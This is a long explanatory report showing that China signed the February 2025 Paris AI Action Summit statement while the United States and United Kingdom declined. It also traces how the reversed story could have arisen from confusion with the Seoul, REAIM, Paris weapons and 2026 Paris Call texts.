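# The misconception that China refused to sign the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit declaration

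## Who signed the Paris declaration, and who did not?

China signed the closing statement of the AI Action Summit, which France and India hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. Some people mistakenly report that China was the country that refused. The document's full title is "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", though most newspapers called it the Paris declaration.

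### The Paris summit

The Paris summit was the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings on AI. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which focused on the safety of advanced AI. The second took place in Seoul in May 2024, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. These meetings end with a joint text that each government is free to sign or not.

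*France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the British organisers capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people representing 30 countries. France brought in more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries and moved the theme from safety to "action", which largely meant adopting AI and investing in it. The larger attendance made consensus harder, but the Paris declaration still had more signatories than the earlier summits' texts. CSIS counts 29 for Bletchley's and 11 for Seoul's, including the European Union.

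President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the Paris summit. Vice President JD Vance represented the United States, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China. The British government also took part and signed separate agreements there on sustainability and cybersecurity. The United States and Britain therefore both attended the summit but chose not to sign the declaration.

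### What the signatories agreed to

The statement is short, at six numbered paragraphs. Its core is a set of six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- conditions in which innovation can thrive, without market concentration
- uses of AI that are good for workers, labour markets and sustainable growth
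- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- closer international cooperation on governance

Nine countries, not including China, launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support things like shared data, computing power and technical assistance. The declaration's signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use that works with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs.

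On governance, the signatories relied heavily on the United Nations. They acknowledged the General Assembly's resolutions on AI and reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both called for in the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. Safety, the whole subject at Bletchley, got one brief paragraph, in which the signatories commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised further work on transparency and on AI's risks to the integrity of information.

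Military AI is outside the text altogether. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version that the French president's office prepared for the press, has a footnote limiting it to "civil applications and use of AI only". The footnote is easy to miss, because some official copies leave it out. (A separate Paris weapons declaration, with far fewer signatories, dealt with human control of AI-enabled weapons.)

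The statement is not binding. It contains no deadlines, no enforcement and no ratification procedure, and the signatories mostly "recognize", "affirm" and "look forward". The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all the member states had voted by 6 February to let the European Commission endorse the text on the Union's behalf, and it lists the decision as approval of an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. Italy voted in favour but attached a note reserving its position on the public interest AI platform because too few details were available. A government could evidently support the statement without joining the projects described in it.

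The wording was also nearly final before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that the Council's secretariat circulated on 7 February, has the same six priorities, two UN processes and civil-uses footnote as the final text. One visible change is in the paragraph on governance. The draft had the participants working "towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", while in the final text they only take note of discussions in other forums. The text that China supported and the other two governments declined had therefore been in circulation, in essentially the same form, for days.

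### The published list

Signing the Paris statement means appearing on the published list of its supporters. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full text online with that list. China is tenth, between Chile and Croatia, and the United States and the United Kingdom are not listed. Canada also signed the statement and had no obvious motive to list China falsely.

The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), a French translation dated 11 February on a French government website, has the same entries in the same order, with "Chine" tenth. France co-hosted the summit and kept the list, so this is about as close to the source as a reader can get.

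The Élysée's English press version has a longer list of 73 entries, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces. Estonia appears twice in it, at fifteen and sixteen, and Cambodia is missing, which moves every country from Canada to Estonia up one place and puts China ninth. The last 15 entries are organisations, among them the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the French university Sciences Po. In the 60-entry list, Estonia appears once, Cambodia is in its proper place, and only two of the organisations are included. The shorter list looks like a later correction, though the Élysée does not seem to have explained the changes. The United States and the United Kingdom are on neither list.

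### Why the totals differ

Canada's list has 60 entries: 58 states, including all 27 EU members, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Most of the figures in the press come from counting these entries in different ways.

The figure of 58 counts only states. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, gave the fullest count on the evening of 11 February, with 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gives 58. The early list numbers its countries up to 58 too, but only because it includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025) gives 57 countries and counts the Vatican separately, which makes the same total.

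The declaration's list of signatories has 60 entries, but two are not countries, so reports that "60 countries" signed are slightly inaccurate.

Counting the 58 states differently does not produce the figure 61, which also appears in several sources. *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), from the Algerian broadcaster AL24 News, attributed the figure to a statement by the Élysée. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* also gives 61 countries. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives a total of 63 signatories, made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS gives 61 "countries and regional blocs", which seems to combine the two categories.

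Late signatures probably explain the difference. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that day that, according to the Élysée, more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Three more signatures would raise 58 to 61 and 60 to 63. The timing fits, since the figure of 58 was current on the evening of 11 February and AL24's report is from the next day. However, the reports give only the higher total and do not name the three countries.

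The figure of 64 comes from HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, an article on a site for human resources managers. The same article gives the figure as 60 in its opening. No other count matches 64, and it may be a mistake.

None of this changes which of the three countries signed. China is on both the early and corrected lists, and the reports that count 61 signatories still exclude the United States and the United Kingdom.

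### Did the United States or the United Kingdom sign later?

There is good evidence that the United Kingdom did not add its name in the months after the summit. On 24 July 2025 a British minister, Twycross (2025), wrote to a member of the House of Lords who had asked about "the UK choosing not to sign the Paris AI declaration". She repeated the explanation the government had given in February and did not say that Britain had since signed, though her letter would have been the natural place to mention it.

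There is no equivalent letter for the United States. The evidence that it did not sign later is the lists of signatories, the reports that used the higher total, and the lack of any announcement that Washington had changed its mind. The lack of an announcement is some evidence because a late American signature would have been major news.

### Two documents that are easy to confuse with it

A PDF of the statement on the Icelandic government's website has a footnote with another list of countries. This is apparently a list of supporters of the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, which the AI statement mentions in its first paragraph. It is not the list of signatories.

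The Pact is about development finance. According to the 4P Secretariat's *Paris pact for people and the planet*, its first principle is that no country should have to choose between fighting poverty and saving the planet, and its supporters want more money for vulnerable economies and a more efficient international financial system. The Pact's website lists 54 supporting countries, including Argentina, Egypt and Vietnam, which are not on Canada's list for the AI statement. Australia, Canada and Japan signed the AI statement but are not on the Pact's list.

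China is not on the Pact's list either. Anyone who mistook that list for the AI statement's signatories would conclude that China had not signed, but no evidence suggests that the false story started this way.

France published the other document, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November 2026. It is about the safe adoption of advanced AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, has the same opening but a different name. A search for "Paris declaration" and "AI" can therefore now lead to a document published 21 months after the summit, and support for that document does not show who signed the summit declaration in February 2025.

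### What the press reported on the day

Journalists correctly reported within hours that China had signed the declaration. At 14:08 GMT on 11 February 2025, the regulatory news service MLex published *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China but not UK or US*.

General news outlets also reported China's signature the same day. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that the co-hosts had secured China's signature but not the UK's or the US's. He added that China had signed "to the surprise of some observers". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* lists China in its second sentence, with France and India, among the countries that signed. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported that more than 60 governments had signed,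 "including China and the European Union".

The headlines from DW, the BBC and Semafor focus on the two countries that refused to sign, and the articles mention China only below the headline. Someone who read only the headlines would not have learned that China signed, but the headlines did not say that China refused.

China's state media also reported the signature. China Daily's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua published on the morning of 12 February, opens with "Around 60 countries, including China".

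## Why did the United States and the United Kingdom decline, and why did China sign?

The British government gave two reasons for refusing to sign. The Chinese government explained in general terms what its signature meant. The American government gave no official reason at the time, so explanations of its refusal rely on Vice President Vance's speech at the summit and on press reports about the negotiations.

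### The United States

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on 11 February, the summit's second day. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He then said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it should make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

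His complaints about regulation were mostly about Europe. He criticised the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for its rules on removing content and on misinformation. He also criticised GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for the legal costs it creates for small firms. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He still wanted "international regulatory regimes", but ones that would foster AI rather than strangle it.

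In his point about bias, Vance promised that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". When he returned to the subject, he first discussed large companies that might use AI to control what people think, and American image generators that had shown George Washington as black. He then turned to "hostile foreign adversaries" that had used AI to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech.

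Vance also warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes, which he said had exported cheap, subsidised CCTV and 5G equipment. Partnering with them, he said, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but both products are major Chinese exports, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was sitting yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a reprinted Guardian report.

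Vance had also walked out of the official dinner at the Élysée the evening before. The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* that he left in protest at comments by China. According to an analysis in Worldcrunch, he left just before Zhang spoke, which makes it unclear which comments he was protesting.

Vance's speech probably explains a good deal of the American refusal, and many commentators have treated it as the explanation. But he did not mention the Paris statement while setting out his four points, and the European laws he attacked do not depend on it. Some of the statement matches what he asked for. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green point out in *Expert Comment*, a piece from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, that the signatories also want to prevent market concentration and to use AI in ways that benefit workers. They see more potential for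 conflict in the environmental priority, which might limit the energy Vance wanted for AI, and in the call for inclusive AI under international frameworks, which some might regard as ideological bias.

The Times reported that the Trump administration opposed the phrase "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed the drafters to remove such language. Heise's *AI summit in Paris*, a German report citing Politico, also identifies the wording on sustainable and inclusive AI as the obstacle. Both words are in the statement's title, so meeting this objection would have required renaming the document as well as editing it. CSIS says Washington also reportedly disliked the references to diversity and environmental challenges and the emphasis on multilateralism, meaning cooperation among many states through bodies such as the UN.

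*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the London defence think tank RUSI, gives a second-hand account of a broader demand. It describes a Times report from the first day of the summit, according to which the United States had stipulated that the statement should not refer to existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

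If this is right, Washington lost on two of the three. The final text mentions an observatory on AI's energy use and refers to the UN several times. It does not mention existential risk, but American pressure may have had little to do with that. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that from the opening address onwards, speakers in Paris told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

None of these reports quotes an American official. They are consistent with each other and with the administration's politics, but they could come from the same few sources. Some observers thought the wording hardly mattered. The Worldcrunch analysis attributes the refusal to a difference in worldview. Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK reported that a source close to the organisers said the refusal was no surprise, given the American stance on regulation.

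On the day, Reuters wrote that the United States "did not immediately explain its reason", in a report reprinted by the website teiss. Two days later, *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, still reported that Washington had given no official explanation. CGTN is hardly neutral, but CSIS, also writing after the summit, could say only what the Americans had "reportedly" objected to. It is less clear whether Washington gave a formal explanation later.

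### The United Kingdom

A British government spokesperson, quoted by the BBC, said on 11 February that the UK had not signed because the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address "harder questions around national security", including the challenge that AI presents. The government also said it agreed with much of the text.

Both complaints describe the statement fairly. Its paragraph on governance refers to a planned UN dialogue and a planned scientific panel, and the signatories promise to avoid duplicating work, but they do not say which body should do what. The statement does not mention national security, partly because a footnote limits it to civil uses. Britain could not easily object to that limit, since the footnote, as Digital Watch reproduces it, describes it as "in line with the approach of previous Summits", which include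 Britain's own.

The security complaint makes more sense if it was about the misuse of civilian AI. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, governments had discussed whether advanced models could make it easier to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The official programme in Paris barely covered these risks. A British government source also said the approach in Paris differed from that at Bletchley, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

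The same source said that Britain had been unable to amend specific language in the declaration. *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament on 7 March, similarly said that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security, but had not reached agreement on all parts of it. Neither identified the disputed passages, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and data, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

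Many people suspected that Britain had simply followed the United States. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". Heise mentions reports that London saw little point in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation and did not want to oppose the Americans. Tasioulas and his colleagues attribute the refusal to Britain's strategic alignment with the United States and its existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, supported the decision and welcomed the chance to keep working closely with "our US partners".

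The British government denied that it had declined to sign because of the United States. "This isn't about the US", a Downing Street spokesperson said, and a minister, Alex Norris, answered "No" when Sky News asked whether Britain was siding with the new administration, as LBC reported. The prime minister's spokesperson also said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner. That is hard to take literally if The Times had published an account of the American demands the day before, as Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts.

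Britain's other actions are better evidence for the denial. It joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI, backed a statement on cybersecurity and, according to Clark, signed an agreement on AI's impact on the workforce. It probably would not have joined the coalition if it had shared the reported American dislike of the word "sustainable". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also pledged during the summit that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington, and in July Twycross wrote that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation.

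The two governments also had different complaints. Britain wanted more detail on global governance, while the United States reportedly wanted less multilateralism. It is possible that Britain had real objections to the text but would still have signed if the United States had. No published document rules this out, and the British government would be unlikely to admit it if it were true.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, said in its *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that by declining to sign, Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI.

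### China

Zhang attended as President Xi Jinping's special representative. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that in his speech he called on other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits more widely and improve global governance. He presented Xi's October 2023 Global Initiative for AI Governance as China's contribution to this, and invited developers from around the world to a conference in Shanghai later in the month. Xinhua's account of the speech includes no comment on particular passages of the statement.

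The day after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that signing "shows our positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). This is the nearest thing to an official Chinese reason, and it is very general.

Guo also said that the summit had "spoke[n] highly" of China's work on a UN General Assembly resolution about building AI capacity, and had mentioned China's 2025 World AI Conference as a milestone. The summit declaration does list the conference among upcoming events, but it doesn't praise China's work on the resolution. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories acknowledge "United Nations General Assembly Resolutions" without naming any of them or crediting China. Delegates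 may have praised the Chinese resolution in their speeches.

An AFP reporter then asked Guo to respond to Vance's remarks and the American refusal. Guo did not directly criticise the refusal. He said that China supported open-source AI, took safety seriously and had helped developing countries build capacity. He also said that it opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and stretching the concept of national security too far.

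Several passages of the statement fit these aims well. The signatories stress the need to "assist developing countries" in building AI capacity, which is also the subject of the resolution Guo mentioned. They want solutions that focus on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", which leaves room for national rules. They also give the UN a central place in future talks on governance.

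These passages probably made the statement attractive to Beijing, but Chinese officials did not say so. The part about open models would have been especially timely because the Chinese company DeepSeek had freely released its reasoning model the month before. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, defended open-source AI in Paris. In Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI*, she argues that openness, despite its risks, helps people find and fix safety flaws. However, she was describing the view of Chinese academics and companies, and she no longer held her government post.

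Relations with France may also have mattered, though this too is an inference. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* notes that Zhang came at France's invitation. On 10 February he met Macron, who thanked Xi for sending a special representative and said that France was willing to strengthen cooperation with China. Refusing the host's text the next day would have been awkward.

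Other passages in the declaration make China's decision to sign harder to explain. The signatories call for AI that is "human rights based" and transparent, and they list human rights law and gender equality among the questions that governments should consider. If Vance was right that authoritarian governments use AI for surveillance and censorship, those practices are hard to reconcile with these passages. The signatories also acknowledge the work of the G7 and the Council of Europe, neither of which includes China. Guo did not mention human rights in his answers about the summit.

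The wording may explain why these passages did not stop China from signing. The signatories only "underline the need for a global reflection" that includes human rights, along with consumer protection, intellectual property and several other subjects, and the statement is not binding. China could therefore accept the language with little consequence, as could any other signatory whose record falls short of it.

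### Criticism of the text itself

Many critics thought the statement was too weak. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, calls the draft that leaked beforehand "a vague, fluffy document" without firm commitments. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign. The institute's head, Max Tegmark, criticised the leaked draft, according to the Irish news site The Journal. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

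In Computer Weekly, Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, complained in more detail that the statement did not build on the safety commitments from the earlier summits and offered no tools for holding technology companies accountable for harm. Like the British government, she thought the text avoided the difficult subjects. Tasioulas and his colleagues disagreed about safety and welcomed the move away from existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights and the future of work.

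The organisers do not seem to have defended the text against these criticisms. According to Heise, France responded to the American and British refusals by playing down the value of the final declaration, which nearly concedes the critics' point. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, made a stronger case for the summit in Computer Weekly, arguing that the money and institutions it produced, including the new public interest AI foundation, were "far more important than the communique".

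## How did the roles come to be reversed?

The origin of the reversed story is hard to trace because very few written examples exist. The closest is a sentence in *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025), an article on the Australian news site South Asia Times. It refers to "the refusal of US and China", which it says "is being seen as a message to China".

The writer almost certainly meant the US and the UK, because the sentence describes the refusal to sign as a message to China. The headline names the right two countries, a later paragraph lists China among the prominent signatories, and the writer quotes DW's report that France and India had secured China's support. The roles are not fully reversed, because the article only replaces the UK with China in one sentence and never claims that the US or the UK signed.

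Eight searches in English and French, covering news sites, research papers and the web, found no second example of the mistake. Searches like these miss most podcasts, private conversations and social media posts, so people may make the mistake more often than these results show, but we have no basis for calling it common.

Researchers who mention the Paris statement seem to report correctly who signed it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that China supported the statement and that the US and the UK refused to sign. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that China did not join the declaration at the previous summit, in Seoul, but signed the one in Paris.

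That history seems the most likely explanation for the misconception, although nobody has shown that it is the cause. China stayed out of several other AI texts, and the United States and Britain supported most of the early ones. Someone who had followed the news until the end of 2024 would have expected the same in Paris. A person who later half-remembered that a major power had refused to sign could easily have assumed it was China.

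### The first texts without China

In November 2023 all three governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on the safety of advanced AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists the 28 signatories Britain invited, including China, the United States and the European Union.

At about the same time, the United States was collecting support for a separate declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that 31 countries had signed it. They included Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany and France, but not China or Russia, according to AIPressRoom's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, a reposted news article. China therefore signed only one of the two declarations, both of which were announced in Britain.

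Support for the American declaration had grown to 58 states by the end of 2024, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The corrected list for the Paris statement happens to have 58 states too, so anyone who remembers only "58 countries" could be thinking of either text.

### The Seoul AI Summit

The May 2024 summit in Seoul produced two texts for governments. Leaders agreed the first, the Seoul Declaration, on 21 May. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as its authors, including the United States and Britain but not China.

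Ministers agreed the second text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the following day. In it, governments promised to work out when an AI model's capabilities would pose "severe risks", for example by helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. The UK government's press release from the end of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, lists all 27 countries and the European Union, again including the United States and Britain but not China.

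China's absence from the Seoul declaration is the best precedent for the reversed story, because the Seoul summit came immediately before Paris in the same series. Someone who remembered that "China didn't sign the AI summit declaration" would be right about Seoul but wrong about Paris.

Even for Seoul, it is not clear that China refused. The UK government wrote that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and that China "engaged" in the ministers' discussions on safety, but it did not say why China was missing from the list of countries on the ministerial statement. Two other Bletchley signatories, Brazil and Ireland, were also missing from that list, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

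Sixteen AI companies signed a separate set of safety commitments in Seoul, and *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) identifies the Chinese developer Zhipu AI as one of them. The paper treats the Chinese government's absence as a sign of "some limitations" to the consensus reached at Bletchley. That seems fair, but the absence isn't enough to infer that China had withdrawn from the discussions.

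### The summits on military AI

Seoul hosted another AI summit four months later, as part of Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series on military uses of AI. On 10 September 2024, the participants adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

China attended but did not endorse the blueprint. The news agency AFP reported this in half a sentence and added that the Chinese embassy in Seoul had not immediately responded to a request for comment. Fortune ran the story under a much stronger headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The website SpaceWar published the same report under a headline that did not mention China, *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

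Fortune's headline is exaggerated in two ways. The blueprint was a set of non-binding principles, so it could not ban anything, and AFP reported that China had not signed it, but not that China had rejected the point about nuclear weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the United States and China have separately agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons decisions.

About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the blueprint, while *International Guidelines for Military AI*, a newsletter article, reports that China "and roughly 30 other countries" did not. But a reader who saw only Fortune's headline would have read "China refuses to sign" and "AI", which make up most of the false story about Paris.

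The next REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. This time the United States, like China, did not sign the declaration. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles, which covered human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and training. Reuters reported this in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), published by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Britain signed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*.

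The phrase "US and China refuse" is very close to the slip in South Asia Times, but that article came out a year earlier, so the Spanish summit cannot explain it. The summit could still explain later mistakes, because people may confuse the two countries that rejected the Paris declaration, the United States and Britain, with the two that rejected the one in A Coruña, the United States and China.

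Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

China's delegation did not publicly reject the aims of the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates an official summary in which the delegation's head, Li Chijiang, called for weapons to stay under human control and for the UN to play its role. It also describes an analysis by Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, who thought China objected to vague terms such as "responsible use", feared that the rules could lock in a Western lead, and wanted room to develop its own military AI. This is a journalist's explanation, and the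 official summary gives no reason for not signing.

Reuters reported that around a third of the countries attending the same summit had agreed to the declaration. *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), an article on the telecoms news site Capacity, opens by saying that around a third of the world's nations "walked away". In fact, 35 countries signed and 50 did not, so about 41% of those attending signed. Capacity seems to have kept the fraction but applied it to the wrong group. The South Asia Times writer seems to have made a similar mistake, keeping the refusal but attributing it to the wrong country.

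Votes at the United Nations, where a country can stay out of a text by abstaining, are another possible source of confusion. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that China abstained on a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, while the United States voted against it. The Assembly also passed a broader resolution on military AI. The United States voted against that one too, but China was not among the five countries that opposed it or the five that abstained.

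### The Paris weapons declaration

The most likely mix-up is with another text from the Paris summit, the "Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems", which France and a much smaller group of countries issued on 11 February 2025, the same day as the main statement.

*Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, France's submission to a UN report on military AI, summarises the central commitment as a promise by supporters not to let an autonomous weapon make life-and-death decisions while operating entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

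The sources differ slightly on how many countries signed. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from the Dutch security think tank HCSS, gives 26 "primarily European states". The newsletter article *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* also gives 26, including Bulgaria, Chile, Greece, Italy, Malta and Portugal. France's later submission gives 28. Two more countries may have joined after the summit, but France does not explain the difference.

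China probably did not sign the weapons declaration. Romansky, an analyst at HCSS, names China as a notable supporter of the main statement and then contrasts this with the narrower, mostly European support for the weapons declaration. If China had signed both, she would have had good reason to say so. This evidence is indirect, and only the official list of signatories could settle the matter. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, the United States and Britain did not sign the weapons declaration either.

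The names make the confusion worse because only the text on weapons has "Paris Declaration" in its official title. A careful researcher who searched for the summit document under that title could find the weapons text instead, find no mention of China, and conclude that China had not signed "the Paris Declaration". That conclusion would probably be true of the weapons text but false of the summit's main statement.

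### New texts in late 2026

Several governments launched new AI texts in the autumn of 2026, and China's absence from them gives the reversed story new material.

In September, Finland and Norway led a call for control of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Neither the United States nor China had joined it when the first reports appeared. Governments can join such calls later, so this does not prove that either country stayed out, let alone refused.

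The Paris Call of 2026 followed on 9 November. It refers to the September call as part of the groundwork for cooperation and is much more specific than the 2025 statement. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to publishing the non-sensitive results, and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers that signed also commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training.

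The Government of the Netherlands published the list of signatories. The nine countries on it are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including the American developers Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, although the US government did not. No Chinese companies are on the list.

This list is especially misleading for anyone checking whether China signed, because the Dutch government posted it under the name "Paris Declaration" and it includes Britain but not China. Someone who mistook it for the list from the 2025 summit would wrongly conclude that Britain signed and China did not.

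Later that month, the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica, a group that cooperates on technology supply chains, signed a "San Francisco Declaration" on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily attacked the declaration in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Few people would mistake it for the Paris declaration, but it adds to the impression that China stays out of international AI declarations.

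### The texts compared

The table shows whether each of the three governments supported the texts that are easiest to confuse, with the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations for comparison.

| Text | Date | Subject | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Safety of advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US-led declaration on military AI | November 2023 | Responsible military use | Yes | Yes | Not among the first 31 |
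| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | AI safety, innovation and inclusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Severe risks from AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint | September 2024 | Military AI | Yes | Co-hosted the summit | No |
| **Paris statement** | **11 February 2025** | **Civil uses of AI** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |
| Paris weapons declaration | 11 February 2025 | Human control of weapons | No | No | Probably not |
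| REAIM declaration | February 2026 | Military AI | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Access to AI and its benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for control of frontier AI | September 2026 | Control of advanced models | Not when first reported | Unclear | Not when first reported |
| Paris Call of 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Safety and security of advanced AI | No | Yes | No |

The Paris statement is the only text in the table that China signed and the other two governments did not. This makes it easy to misremember, because anyone guessing from the usual pattern would get it wrong.

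### Checking the claim

The sentence "China refused to sign the Paris AI declaration" has no date, and at least three documents could fit the description. A reader first needs to find out which one the writer means.

The surrounding text often shows which document a writer means. A mention of Vance, Modi or the AI Action Summit points to February 2025, and the phrase "inclusive and sustainable" AI points to the main statement. Discussion of autonomous weapons or human control over the use of force suggests the weapons declaration. If the writer discusses model evaluations or names OpenAI as a signatory, the document is probably the Paris Call of 2026. The publication date also helps, since nothing written before November 2026 can be about the Paris Call.

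The next step is to find that document's list of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's published list for the main statement has China in tenth place, so the claim that China refused to sign it is false. The Dutch government's list for the Paris Call does not include China, so it is correct to say that China did not sign that one. China probably did not sign the weapons declaration either, but a careful writer would check the official list first.

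A government's absence from a list of signatories does not show that it refused to sign. It may have missed the deadline or never received an invitation. Britain's refusal is clear because it took part in the negotiations and then explained publicly why it would not sign. No comparable evidence is available that China refused to sign either the weapons declaration or the Paris Call, so the most anyone could write is that it did not sign them.

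If the sentence is about the summit's main statement, as it usually would be, the correction needs to say both that China signed the Paris AI declaration in February 2025 and that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to.

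## What does China's signature show about its position on AI governance?

China's signature gives little support to either of two opposite claims that people can use the Paris episode to make. The first is that China rejects international rules on AI, so other countries gain nothing by restraining themselves, which the false story that China refused to sign would support. The fact that China signed seems to support the second claim, that Paris showed China to be the cooperative power and the United States the obstacle.

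### The claim that China rejects AI rules

Some people argue that if China will not accept limits on its AI, any country that slows its own developers gives China an advantage without making anyone safer. If China had refused to sign even a non-binding statement in Paris, they could have cited that refusal as an example.

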